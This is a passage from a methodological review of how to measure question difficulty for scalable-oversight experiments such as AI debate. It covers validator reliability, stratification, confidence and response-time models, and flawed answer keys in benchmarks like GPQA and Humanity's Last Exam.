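The same shrinkage affects comparisons between protocols. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) divides its questions into easy and hard ones using a model's answers rather than human validators. After debates, overseers answered 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones correctly. After consultancies with a single consultant, they answered 73.5% and 56.7% correctly. Debate's advantage was therefore 9 points in both strata. Misplaced questions can't explain this advantage, but they could make it look more similar across the strata than it is. If the multiplier were 0.6, a true difference of 5 points between the strata would appear as 3, which would be easy to miss.

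Small strata make such differences hard to detect even when the sorting is perfect. Splitting Diamond's 198 questions three ways leaves 66 per stratum. At 70% accuracy, with one judgment per question, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/66), or about 11 points. The margin on the difference in accuracy between two strata is about 16 points. If unaided and aided judgments are independent and each is about 70% accurate, the margin on a difference in uplift between two strata is 22 points. A stratum would need about 320 questions to bring the margin on its own accuracy down to 5 points.

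Collecting several judgments per question helps, but it doesn't replace adding more questions. Twenty overseers who judge the same ten questions can measure precisely how hard those ten are, but another ten might be much harder or easier.

### Cut-offs, quantiles and regression

Researchers can divide questions into strata by applying a fixed cut-off to their difficulty scores, such as "fewer than half of the validators were right". The cut-off means the same thing in every question set, provided that the validators and conditions are the same, but the strata can have very unequal sizes. For example, only 142 of the 543 questions about QuALITY's miscellaneous nonfiction are HARD, and 46 of those are in the test portion.

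Quantiles divide the questions into groups of equal size, such as thirds. This spreads the precision evenly, but the hardest third of one set may be easier than the easiest third of another. Quantiles also require scores with enough distinct values. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* samples about equally from three groups of items, sorted by how divided the human labels were, which is feasible with 100 labels per item. Three validators can produce only four scores, so an exact division into thirds would usually separate questions with the same score. On Diamond, the non-experts' answers can't produce three groups, because at most one non-expert answered each question correctly.

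Regression uses all the questions without dividing them into two groups, so questions near the middle don't have to go into either. In its simplest form, it models the chance of a correct judgment as a function of the question's difficulty, the protocol and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product shows whether the protocol's benefit grows or shrinks as questions get harder.

But regression doesn't remove measurement error. Suppose an overseer's accuracy rises by 0.5 points for each point of true non-expert accuracy. A straight-line fit to the raw shares from three validators, with a reliability of 0.43, would show a rise of only 0.21 points. Using the shrunken estimates instead corrects this on average, as long as the beta-binomial model is roughly right, but the result will still be less precise than one based on more validators.

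A straight line can also miss a pattern that strata would show. The gap between the AI judges JEV and GPT-6 appeared at middle difficulty, and a single slope could hide it. For most experiments, the best choice is probably to run a regression on shrunken estimates, allow for a curve, and also report the raw accuracies in two or three broad strata. Researchers should choose the cut-offs before they see the results, because with a handful of validators, a small change in a cut-off moves many questions into a different stratum.

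### When validators and overseers face different conditions

Adding validators makes a difficulty score more reliable but doesn't change what it measures. A thousand speed readers would give a very precise estimate of how hard a question is for someone who sees the text for 40 seconds. How well that estimate applies to an overseer depends on how similar the overseer's conditions are to the speed readers'.

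The single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues used fairly similar conditions. Its overseers also came from Mechanical Turk, and they could look at the whole text for 90 seconds while choosing between two options. One group saw only the text, another also saw quotes that a writer had selected, and a third saw the text, the quotes and written arguments for each answer. The text-only group therefore provides a separate measure of unaided difficulty under the experiment's own conditions, although only three people in each group judged each question. The exact time limit may not have mattered much, because pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

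Larger changes are harder to dismiss. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 32 overseers for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best for the main experiment, where they had five minutes per judgment. The questions came from the single-turn experiment, and speed readers had got many of them wrong. With the text and selected quotes but no arguments, the overseers were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time and abstained on the rest. Extra time, selected quotes, fewer options and better readers all made the task easier, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

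This experiment also shows how scoring rules can change apparent difficulty. When the researchers gave people a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the share of correct answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%. When people did answer, their accuracy hardly changed (81% and 82%). A proxy that counts abstentions as wrong would therefore make the questions look 11.5 points harder with the stronger incentive. QuALITY's speed validation has the same weakness because it counts blank answers as wrong, although its instructions encouraged people to guess.

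The mismatch is greatest when the overseers can't see the text at all. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, 97% of the overseers' starting probabilities were between 35% and 65%. If these probabilities are a fair guide, unaided accuracy was close to 50% on nearly every question, regardless of how many speed readers had found the answer. Sorting such questions by unaided difficulty is impractical. If their true accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a + b is 99. Twenty judgments per question would then have a reliability of only 0.17, and reaching 0.8 would take almost 400.

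The stated probabilities may understate how well people could have guessed. Michael and colleagues scored only the final probability, so an overseer had little reason to think hard about the first one. Khan and colleagues' overseers scored 60% without any arguments, which by the guessing formula is equivalent to knowing the answer 20% of the time and guessing the rest of the time. Some questions in such a set must therefore have an unaided accuracy of at least 60%, and the spread may be wider than 5 points.

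Questions may still differ in how hard they are to judge after a debate. To check, Michael and colleagues compared the variance of correct judgments across all human debates with the average variance among debates about the same question. The second figure should be smaller if some questions were consistently harder, but it was slightly larger, at 0.15 against 0.13. The test is weak, though, because there were only about 1.45 debates per question. If a fifth of the variation came from the questions, the expected figure would fall from 0.13 to about 0.11, and so few repeated debates couldn't reliably detect that difference. The result is compatible with either no differences in difficulty among these HARD questions or substantial ones.

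When unaided accuracy is about 50% in every stratum, uplift is accuracy with the protocol minus about 50%. Any real difference in uplift between strata then reflects how hard the answers are to check.

### Who counts as a non-expert, and what they can use

The term "non-expert" covers very different groups. GPQA's validators were highly skilled people working outside their own fields. For QuALITY, 148 people took a reading test and only 45 passed, so the speed validators were better readers than the average applicant. Zhang and colleagues define novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they gave their multiple-choice and written questions to ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also studies novices, but 88% of its internet-only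 group were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about two thirds had spent at least a year in college without getting a degree. A question that is hard for Zhang and colleagues' ten novices could be routine for that group.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who include a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It warns that small samples give noisy baselines. Reports of difficulty scores should include the same information, along with the time limit, the number of answer options, the payment for correct answers and the tools people could use.

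Access to AI models makes questions much easier for novices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, novices' mean score was 0.051 with internet access alone and 0.277 when they also had AI models. Experts usually outscore novices, but experts without AI scored 0.222, less than the novices with AI.

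AI access can also change which of two tasks looks harder. Without AI, novices scored 0.167 on one biology coding task and 0.582 on a long virology task, so the coding task looked far harder. With AI, they scored 0.778 and 0.534, so the coding task looked easier. The comparison is imperfect because different people did the two tasks, the scoring differed, and everyone doing the virology task received a key research paper. Still, a single correction for AI access, such as subtracting a fixed number of points from every score, would fail here.

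Even one validator who secretly uses AI can distort a small panel's results. If two of GPQA's three non-experts each have a 34% chance of answering a question correctly, and the third copies a current model that is right 95% of the time, the panel's expected accuracy rises from 34% to 54%. The chance that at most one non-expert answers correctly, as Diamond requires, falls from 73% to 46%.

Researchers who want to measure difficulty for people working without AI therefore have to enforce the restriction. Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written summaries, and logged all use of the models on their platform. They couldn't rule out AI use elsewhere, but most people doing the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay and had little reason to cheat. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks with an expert baseline, describes stricter checks.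 Its researchers took screenshots through the freelancing platform Upwork and compared people's submissions with AI-generated answers. Such checks matter most when validators earn large bonuses for correct answers, as GPQA's did, because bonuses meant to encourage effort also reward cheating.

Ordinary web access can also change a measure. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public sets posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one set early and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. Non-expert accuracy with web access partly measures how easy an answer is to find, so a score collected when a question set was new may no longer apply once people have discussed the questions online.

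## What do confidence and time spent say about difficulty?

Whether one validator answers a question correctly is weak evidence of how hard it is. At little extra cost, researchers can also record how confident each validator is in their answer, how hard they think other people would find the question, and how long they took. This information matters most when only one or two experts see each question, which often happens because experts are expensive. But all three measures also depend on things other than difficulty.

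### Confidence in one's own answer

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a well-calibrated group can still be confidently wrong about particular questions. Suppose everyone answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets the same ten wrong because they share a misconception. They are perfectly calibrated, but the ten questions they all get wrong have the same confidence score as the other ninety. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because they would make the same mistake.

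A strong misconception can even reverse the difficulty ranking. If most laypeople are sure that democratic leadership produced the most work in Lewin, Lippitt and White's experiment, they will answer that question with high confidence and very low accuracy. They will have low confidence on a question about an obscure date, but some will guess correctly. Sorting by confidence would put the leadership question in the easier stratum, even though fewer people answer it correctly.

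An expert's confidence also can, at best, only measure how difficult a question is for experts. A contract lawyer may be certain of an answer that laypeople can only guess at.

Confidence is even harder to interpret once people have seen an AI's answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Modulo Research, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also received AI-written suggestions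 about what to look up.

Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, and participants would have done about as well by always agreeing with the AI. On the twelve questions that the AI got wrong, participants grew more confident in its answer after reading it, and again after doing their own research. The paper charts these increases but doesn't state their size. The pattern persisted when the researchers offered the last 39 participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer.

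The research helped somewhat, because participants moved less toward the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The questions themselves may also have been misleading, so that online research would have led people to the same wrong answers without any AI. Looking at how people who never saw the AI's answers did on the same twelve questions would help settle this, but the study had only ten such people.

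Either way, using final confidence as a proxy for difficulty would have made these twelve questions look easier than they were. Researchers should therefore ask for confidence before showing anyone an AI's answer. Even then, confidence may not separate easy questions from hard ones well. The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes in full a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered similar questions. Before getting any help, they were right 55% of the time overall and 60% of the time when they said they were doing more than guessing.

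A better measure is the probability a person assigns to the correct answer. On a two-option question, someone 90% sure of the wrong option assigns 10% to the correct one, someone guessing assigns 50%, and someone 90% sure of the correct option assigns 90%. This measure correctly rates questions that people get wrong because of a shared misconception as hard, but it requires a trustworthy answer key.

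### Expert ratings of difficulty for other people

Experts who find a question easy may still realize that a beginner would struggle with it, so researchers can directly ask them to estimate how beginners would do. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) compared such estimates with real exam results. Three professors at the University of Groningen estimated what percentage of students had correctly answered each of 112 true-or-false questions. Of these, 59 came from an undergraduate course on neural networks and 53 from a master's course on machine learning. The professors knew the subject but had never taught these courses. They saw the correct answers and one example question with its actual success rate.

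The table shows the rank correlation between the estimates and the students' success rates. The correlation is 1 if both put the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Gemini 2.5, a language model, received the same instructions as the professors.

| Source of the estimates | Neural networks | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
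| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three professors | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5, all questions at once | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The professors could barely tell easy questions from hard ones. Their estimates had a typical error of 18 to 36 percentage points, depending on the professor and the course. Predicting the course average for every question gave a typical error of 17 points in the neural networks course and 13 in the machine learning course. Noise in the exam results can't explain much of the professors' error, because five of the six exams had between 71 and 119 students.

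Averaging the three professors' estimates didn't help either. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have canceled some of them. But the professors agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that they shared an idea of what makes a question hard that didn't match the students' experience.

The comparison with Gemini is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. With 50 to 60 questions, a correlation of this size has a 95% margin of error of about 0.26, which is larger than Gemini's lead over the best professor in either course. The lead also disappeared when Gemini saw all the questions together. A model trained on past success rates and on other language models' uncertainty about each question did much better, with correlations as high as 0.85 and 0.58, but those figures come from only 12 and 11 test questions.

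Experts probably misjudge novices partly because they can't easily ignore what they know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Experts recall definitions and skip steps without noticing, so they don't count them as obstacles. Seeing the correct answer may make this worse, because answers often look obvious in hindsight.

Experts may also rate how advanced the material is, but a novice's success depends just as much on how tempting the wrong answer is. One practice question from the machine learning course asks whether a model's average error on its training data is always less than or equal to its expected error on new data. The statement is false because it covers any model, including one that nobody has fitted to that data. But students learn that trained models usually have lower error on their training data than on new data, so a student who remembers this and overlooks the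 word "any" may well answer "true". On some exam questions, fewer than 40% of students answered correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet Zotos and colleagues found that the best professors' estimates were seldom below 50%.

These results may understate what experts can do on a more varied question set. The questions in an exam all come from one course, so few differ greatly in difficulty. An expert could presumably tell a school physics question from a graduate one. But an expert's ratings are unlikely to be precise enough to form strata within a set that researchers have already filtered for difficulty.

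### What lengthens the time spent on a question

Harder questions often take longer, but a question can also take longer just because it involves more work. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, van der Linden (2009) compares adding two three-digit numbers with adding the same two numbers plus two two-digit numbers. The second sum takes more time, but anyone who can do the first can do the second. In an oversight experiment, a question about a 6,000-word story may likewise take longer than one about a 1,500-word story without being harder.

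The payment scheme also affects how long people spend on a question. A fixed fee per question rewards finishing quickly, an hourly wage gives people no reason to hurry, and a bonus for correct answers rewards persistence. GPQA's non-experts, who could earn large bonuses, spent over 35 minutes per question on average. They might have stopped much sooner for a flat fee, even though the questions would have been just as hard.

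Time spent can reveal little about difficulty when participants are told how long to work. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, all participants were asked to aim for 20 minutes of research per question. Those in the first group who reached a conclusion early had to spend the remaining time checking the AI's other claims. The second group could stop early or continue past 20 minutes, but few continued. Times from such a study will cluster around 20 minutes whether a question is easy or hard.

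Giving up has the opposite effect, since people may abandon the hardest questions after a minute. Some models assume that people take longer the further a question's difficulty exceeds their ability, which *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Response Times with Dynamic Latent Ability* describes as a popular assumption. The assumption can't hold for questions that people give up on.

Time and accuracy can be related in either direction. People usually do better on a given question if they take longer over it, but van der Linden reviews several studies of real tests in which correct answers were faster than wrong ones, probably because people answer quickly when they know the answer. Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in Bowman and colleagues' MMLU transcripts, where participants sent the model 4.5 messages on average when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. There was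 no such relationship on QuALITY, where everyone had a five-minute limit.

### A joint model of time and accuracy

To use time as a proxy, researchers have to separate slow questions from slow people. The model in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, van der Linden (2005), does this with one equation for time and another for accuracy. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes it as the most popular method for analyzing the two together. If person j takes time Tᵢⱼ on question i, then

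ln Tᵢⱼ = βᵢ − τⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here βᵢ is the question's time intensity, meaning how much time it tends to require, τⱼ is the person's speed, and εᵢⱼ is random variation with a normal distribution. The model uses the logarithm because times can't be negative and a few are usually very long. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × Φ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the person's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones, and cᵢ is the chance of guessing correctly. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

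Suppose an average person, with τ = 0 and θ = 0, typically needs 20 minutes for a question about a long contract and 10 minutes for a short trick question. The time intensities are ln 20 = 3.00 and ln 10 = 2.30. A person who works twice as fast has τ = 0.69 and typically needs 10 minutes for the contract question. Researchers who looked only at raw times would see 10 minutes both for the fast person on the contract question and for the average person on the trick question, and might conclude that the questions were equally demanding.

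The accuracy equation may rank the two questions in the opposite order from the time equation. Suppose a = 1 and both questions have two options, so c = 0.5. If the contract question has a difficulty of −1 and the trick question a difficulty of 1, the average person answers the contract question correctly 92% of the time and the trick question 58% of the time. The contract question is then much easier, even though it takes twice as long.

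A second level of the model estimates how speed relates to ability across people and how time intensity relates to difficulty across questions. If time intensity and difficulty are strongly related, the time people spend on a question helps predict its difficulty. Van der Linden reports a correlation of 0.65 between the two in one computerized test, but the figure could be very different for questions that most people can't answer.

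On the same test, abler people spent more time because the computer gave them harder questions, even though speed was unrelated to ability. Researchers who assign difficult questions to their best validators would create the same pattern. If each expert answers a separate set of questions, the model can't be used to separate the expert's speed from the time the questions require. Experts should therefore answer overlapping sets, or researchers should assign the questions at random.

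The model also assumes that each person works at a steady speed, and that a person's time and accuracy on a question are unrelated once speed and ability are known. Bolsinova and Molenaar (2018), in *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy*, found that the second assumption often fails. Very fast answers may be guesses, while very slow ones may come from an inefficient method that produces more errors. In the educational test they analyzed, most questions had a curved relationship between time and accuracy. A researcher who treats every fast answer as a sign of an easy question will therefore mistake questions on which people guessed for easy ones.

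### Time limits and unfinished attempts

If a validator is still working when a 30-minute limit expires, researchers know only that the question would have taken more than 30 minutes. Statisticians call such a time censored. Recording it as 30 minutes makes very slow questions look alike, and discarding it is worse because only attempts finished within the limit remain.

Instead, the model should use the probability that the time would exceed the limit. For a limit of C minutes, this is

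P(Tᵢⱼ > C) = 1 − Φ((ln C − βᵢ + τⱼ)/σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the random variation. Suppose σ = 0.5 and an average person typically needs 40 minutes for one question and 80 for another. About 72% of average-speed validators would reach the 30-minute limit on the first question and about 98% on the second. If researchers wrote down 30 minutes for each of them, both questions would have a median of 30 minutes. The share of validators who reach the limit shows that the second question takes longer, although separating 72% from 98% reliably would require more than a handful of people.

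This correction works for people who run out of time, but not for those who give up. Someone who gives up after five minutes would also have needed longer, but people are more likely to give up when they see no way forward, so when they stop depends on the question's difficulty. Researchers should record giving up as a separate outcome. QuALITY's speed validators had less than a minute with the text, so their reading time can't distinguish one question from another, and only their accuracy is useful.

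A time limit also affects accuracy, because people who run out of time have to guess. Correcting the times doesn't undo this, so accuracy still measures difficulty only under that limit.

### When the extra measurements are worth having

Time adds the most when few validators have answered a question. In the earlier example where true accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 22 points, one validator's answer has a reliability of 0.20. Suppose time intensity correlates at 0.65 with difficulty and, after adjusting for the validator's speed, half of the variation in log times reflects real differences between questions. Combining the validator's answer with their time then raises the reliability to 0.34, about the same as adding a second validator's answer. With fifteen validators, adding their times raises it only from 0.79 to 0.82.

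The gain depends heavily on the correlation between time and difficulty. If that correlation is 0.3 instead of 0.65, one validator's time raises the reliability only from 0.20 to 0.23. Researchers therefore can't assume that recording time helps as much as adding a second validator without checking how closely time follows difficulty on their own questions.

Confidence can also separate questions with the same score. Two experts may both answer a pair of two-option questions correctly, but with 95% confidence on the first and 55% on the second. Their answers to the second could easily have been lucky guesses. In a set such as GPQA Diamond, where at most one of three non-experts answered each question correctly, confidence and time could help rank questions with the same accuracy.

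Experts' confidence and times are still only indirect evidence of how hard questions are for overseers. Researchers could check how useful they are by having 20 people like the overseers answer 50 of the questions without help, then testing how well the experts' confidence and times predict those people's accuracy. That would take 1,000 judgments, compared with 8,960 for all 448 questions in GPQA's main set. If confidence and times don't predict accuracy on questions that weren't used to fit the predictions, the researchers should not use them to form strata.

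## How can a hard question be told from a flawed one?

A question is scored as hard when people fail to give the keyed answer. They may fail because the question is difficult, because the answer key is wrong, or because the wording allows more than one answer. Flawed questions therefore tend to fall into the hard stratum, where they lower the scores of even the best overseers.

### Why flawed questions collect in the hard stratum

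When a four-option question has a wrong key, people who know the subject choose the true answer and are marked wrong. The rest guess, and match the key about a quarter of the time. If every validator guesses, the question gets QuALITY's HARD label 90% of the time, and validators who know the subject raise that percentage. The main exception is a wrong key that reflects a popular misconception, which can make the question look easy.

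Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and the hard stratum includes 90% of those 50 but only 30% of the 950 sound questions. The hard stratum then contains 45 wrongly keyed questions and 285 sound ones, so about 14% of its keys are wrong. The easy stratum contains 5 wrongly keyed questions and 665 sound ones, so under 1% of its keys are wrong. An overseer who always knew the true answer would score about 86% on the hard stratum and 99% on the easy one. The 13-point gap would look like an effect of difficulty, but it would come entirely from the wrong keys.

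In general, the wrongly keyed share of the hard stratum is

e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × s),

where e is the share of all questions with a wrong key, f is the share of those that land in the hard stratum, and s is the share of sound questions that do. The stricter the definition of "hard", the worse the problem becomes. If only 10% of sound questions qualified, 32% of the hard stratum would be wrongly keyed.

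Ambiguous wording has a weaker effect. If validators split evenly between two readings of a question and the key fits only one, about half will be right, and a majority of five validators will be wrong half the time. If 5% of questions were ambiguous in this way and the other figures stayed the same, ambiguous questions would make up 8% of the hard stratum and just under 4% of the easy one.

Wrong keys also shrink uplift. Suppose each question has two options, one of which is true, and the key is wrong for a share w of the questions. An overseer whose true accuracy is p will get a measured accuracy of

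w + p × (1 − 2w).

If a protocol raises true accuracy from 55% to 75% in both strata, the measured uplift is 19.7 points in the easy stratum but 14.5 in the hard one. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the protocol works less well on hard questions.

This calculation assumes that the true answer is still one of the two options. It usually is when researchers keep the best distractor, because careful readers find the true answer tempting. But when researchers pick at random from the options marked wrong, as Kenton and colleagues did for GPQA, they drop the true answer two thirds of the time, and the overseer has to choose between two wrong answers.

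### What expert agreement shows

When an expert disagrees with the answer key, either may be wrong. Experts agreed with the key on 65% of GPQA's extended set, or 74% if the mistakes they admitted are counted as agreement. In his NYU post, Rein treats the remaining 26% as the maximum share of questions that could be flawed. But this limit holds only if every question on which experts agree with the key is sound.

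Agreement can also be a false positive, where an expert picks the keyed answer for a wrong reason. The expert may have guessed, made two errors that canceled out, or learned the same outdated fact as the question writer from the same textbook. Adding validators makes lucky agreement rarer, but it doesn't help much with an error that most people in the field share.

Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. All of them passed expert validation, but some may be false positives, flawed questions that passed anyway. He guesses that these are rare but says he has no measurement to support this. The only way he can think of to measure them is to have writers and validators discuss each question and compare their reasoning.

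A rough calculation shows how filtering by expert agreement depends on how often experts pick the keyed answer on flawed questions. Suppose 80% of the submitted questions are sound, and experts pick the keyed answer on 86% of the sound questions and 25% of the flawed ones. Overall agreement is then 74%, as in GPQA. If two experts answer independently and researchers keep only the questions on which both match the key, 98% of those will be sound. If experts instead match the key on 80% of sound questions and 50% of flawed ones, overall agreement is still 74%, but only 91% of the remaining questions will be sound. If they match it equally often on both kinds, the share of sound questions stays at 80%.

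Experts can also agree with the key on a question they know is flawed, because some mistakes are predictable. The quantum computing question described earlier had a wrong coefficient as well as faulty terminology. A physicist later told Rein that the keyed answer was recognizable anyway, because it met conditions that any valid answer must meet. Such a question has a usable key, but it partly tests whether people can work out what the writer meant. In a debate, one side could also truthfully point out the errors and confuse the overseer.

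Rein argues that a set with many flawed questions is still useful up to a ceiling, which is the share of questions that are sound. If that share is 74%, differences between models that score below 74% mostly reflect knowledge and reasoning. Above 74%, gains increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Experiments that score by difficulty need a separate ceiling for each stratum, because a ceiling averaged over all questions would be too low for the easy ones and too high for the hard ones.

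Later evidence suggests that Diamond is near the top of Rein's range. The three best models on the Vals AI page all score around 95%. If 26% of the questions were flawed, models could match that many of the answer keys only if they were very good at predicting mistakes or had seen the answers in training. It is plausible that they saw the answers, because the set is public, so the scores alone don't establish where Diamond falls in that range.

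Human experts have also re-examined Diamond. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled questions for oversight experiments, with long solutions, some correct and some containing known errors. They marked seven of Diamond's 198 questions as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers (*FindTheFlaws*, extended version, 2025). For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt.

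The seven unreliable questions are only 3.5% of the set, though the new experts would have missed any errors they shared with the writers. But these seven could account for most of the top model's apparent errors, since only about nine of its answers don't match the key. If the model answered all seven correctly and the key was wrong each time, only about two of its apparent errors would be real. Researchers who wanted to test overseers on the AI's mistakes would then be testing them mostly on questions the AI got right.

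### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in over a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, sent a question to human reviewers only if leading AI models failed to answer it correctly. All the models tested had to fail a short-answer question, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question. About 13,000 questions passed this test, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates before the final selection, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

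A wrong key helps a question pass this kind of test, because a model that gives the true answer counts as having failed. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of them passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. Human reviewers could have removed many of these, but the organizers didn't expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

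FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit, which combined a literature-searching agent with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

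One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas made up the smallest share of all matter on Earth in 2002. The keyed answer is oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid at normal temperatures and published surveys of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered "radon" would have lost the point despite reading the question reasonably.

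Before release, Phan and colleagues had audited two samples of 300 questions, using outside experts and giving the question writers a chance to reply. They revised or removed questions after the first audit and used the second to estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. In response to FutureHouse, they also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. That rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

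Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an error. Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer key. Some questions draw on the writers' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are good reasons not to treat one expert's objection as proof that the key is wrong. But the writers had an incentive to defend their questions, since accepted ones could earn them up to $5,000 and co-authorship. An answer that only its writer can confirm is also a poor basis for scoring an overseer, even if it is true.

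A larger audit suggests that the problem extends well beyond biology and chemistry. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the question, answer and explanation for all 2,500 items, with AI models providing additional solutions. They accepted 641 items unchanged, revised 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions affected only the explanation, which doesn't influence scores, but they changed the question or the answer in 624 items, a quarter of the set.

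These items had looked extremely hard for AI. Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions and between 43% and 52% on the corrected ones, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14% to 52%. After correction, every model scored at least as well on these items as on the whole set, so the flaws seem to explain most of their apparent extra difficulty. However, the auditors used models' answers to help find and repair errors, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models agreed on the true answer. This would raise the scores after correction.

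One of the corrections shows that a wrong key can be hard to tell from an ambiguous question. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a main model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the main model would accept proposals if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had seen such rounding differences could reasonably defend the original answer.

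### Finding flawed questions from patterns of answers

Checking every question by hand is expensive, so several groups use patterns in AI models' answers to decide which questions experts should check first. The overall share of answers that match the key is of little help, because it can be the same for a hard question and a wrongly keyed one. It is more useful to compare how often weak and strong models match the key. Suppose 20% of weak models and 40% of strong models match it on one question, and 50% of weak models and 10% of strong models match it on another. With equal numbers of weak and strong models, both questions have an overall score of 30%, but the first is probably just hard and the second probably has a wrong key.

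The Stanford AI Lab describes a method based on this idea, which flags a question if models that get it right tend to do worse on the rest of the set, or if correct answers to it don't correlate with correct answers to other individual questions. The researchers tried three such statistics on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where human reviewers had already found 88 invalid questions among 997. Each statistic detected different flaws, and none detected all of them.

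They then applied the method to nine question sets and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the set where the method did best, the experts confirmed that 84% of these questions were invalid. Some flaws were unrelated to the subject being tested. In a Thai exam, for instance, scanning software had misread the numeral seven as three.

Of the roughly 30 invalid questions in a sample of 100 from GSM8K, one was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and about 28 had grading errors, such as software that accepted "4" but rejected "$4.00". This kind of grading error is rarely a concern in oversight experiments, where overseers usually choose between fixed options. An error rate from an audit of short-answer questions may therefore be far too high for a multiple-choice experiment.

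Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn the same idea into a statistical test. They use a model much like the accuracy equation in the previous section, but with a ceiling:

P(correct) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)).

The symbols mean the same as before, except that answerer j is now an AI model and σ replaces Φ. The ceiling dᵢ is the chance that an extremely strong model gives the keyed answer. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. They flag the question if the second version fits better, which happens when stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer.

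They applied the test to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven sets. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those without a single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. But an AI model made these classifications by combining other models' opinions, so the figures partly measure whether AI models agree.

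The method flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions, a share similar to the one from the human re-examination. But its accuracy on GPQA is unknown, because Land and Bikel considered the questions too hard to check without experts. They assumed that all the answer keys were right when they calculated how often the flags were correct.

Oversight researchers have a particular reason not to delete flagged questions automatically. If strong models share a misconception about a sound question, they will all reject the true answer, and the answer key will look wrong. Those are the questions on which an overseer most needs to catch the AI's mistake. Deleting them would make trusting the AI look like a better strategy than it is.

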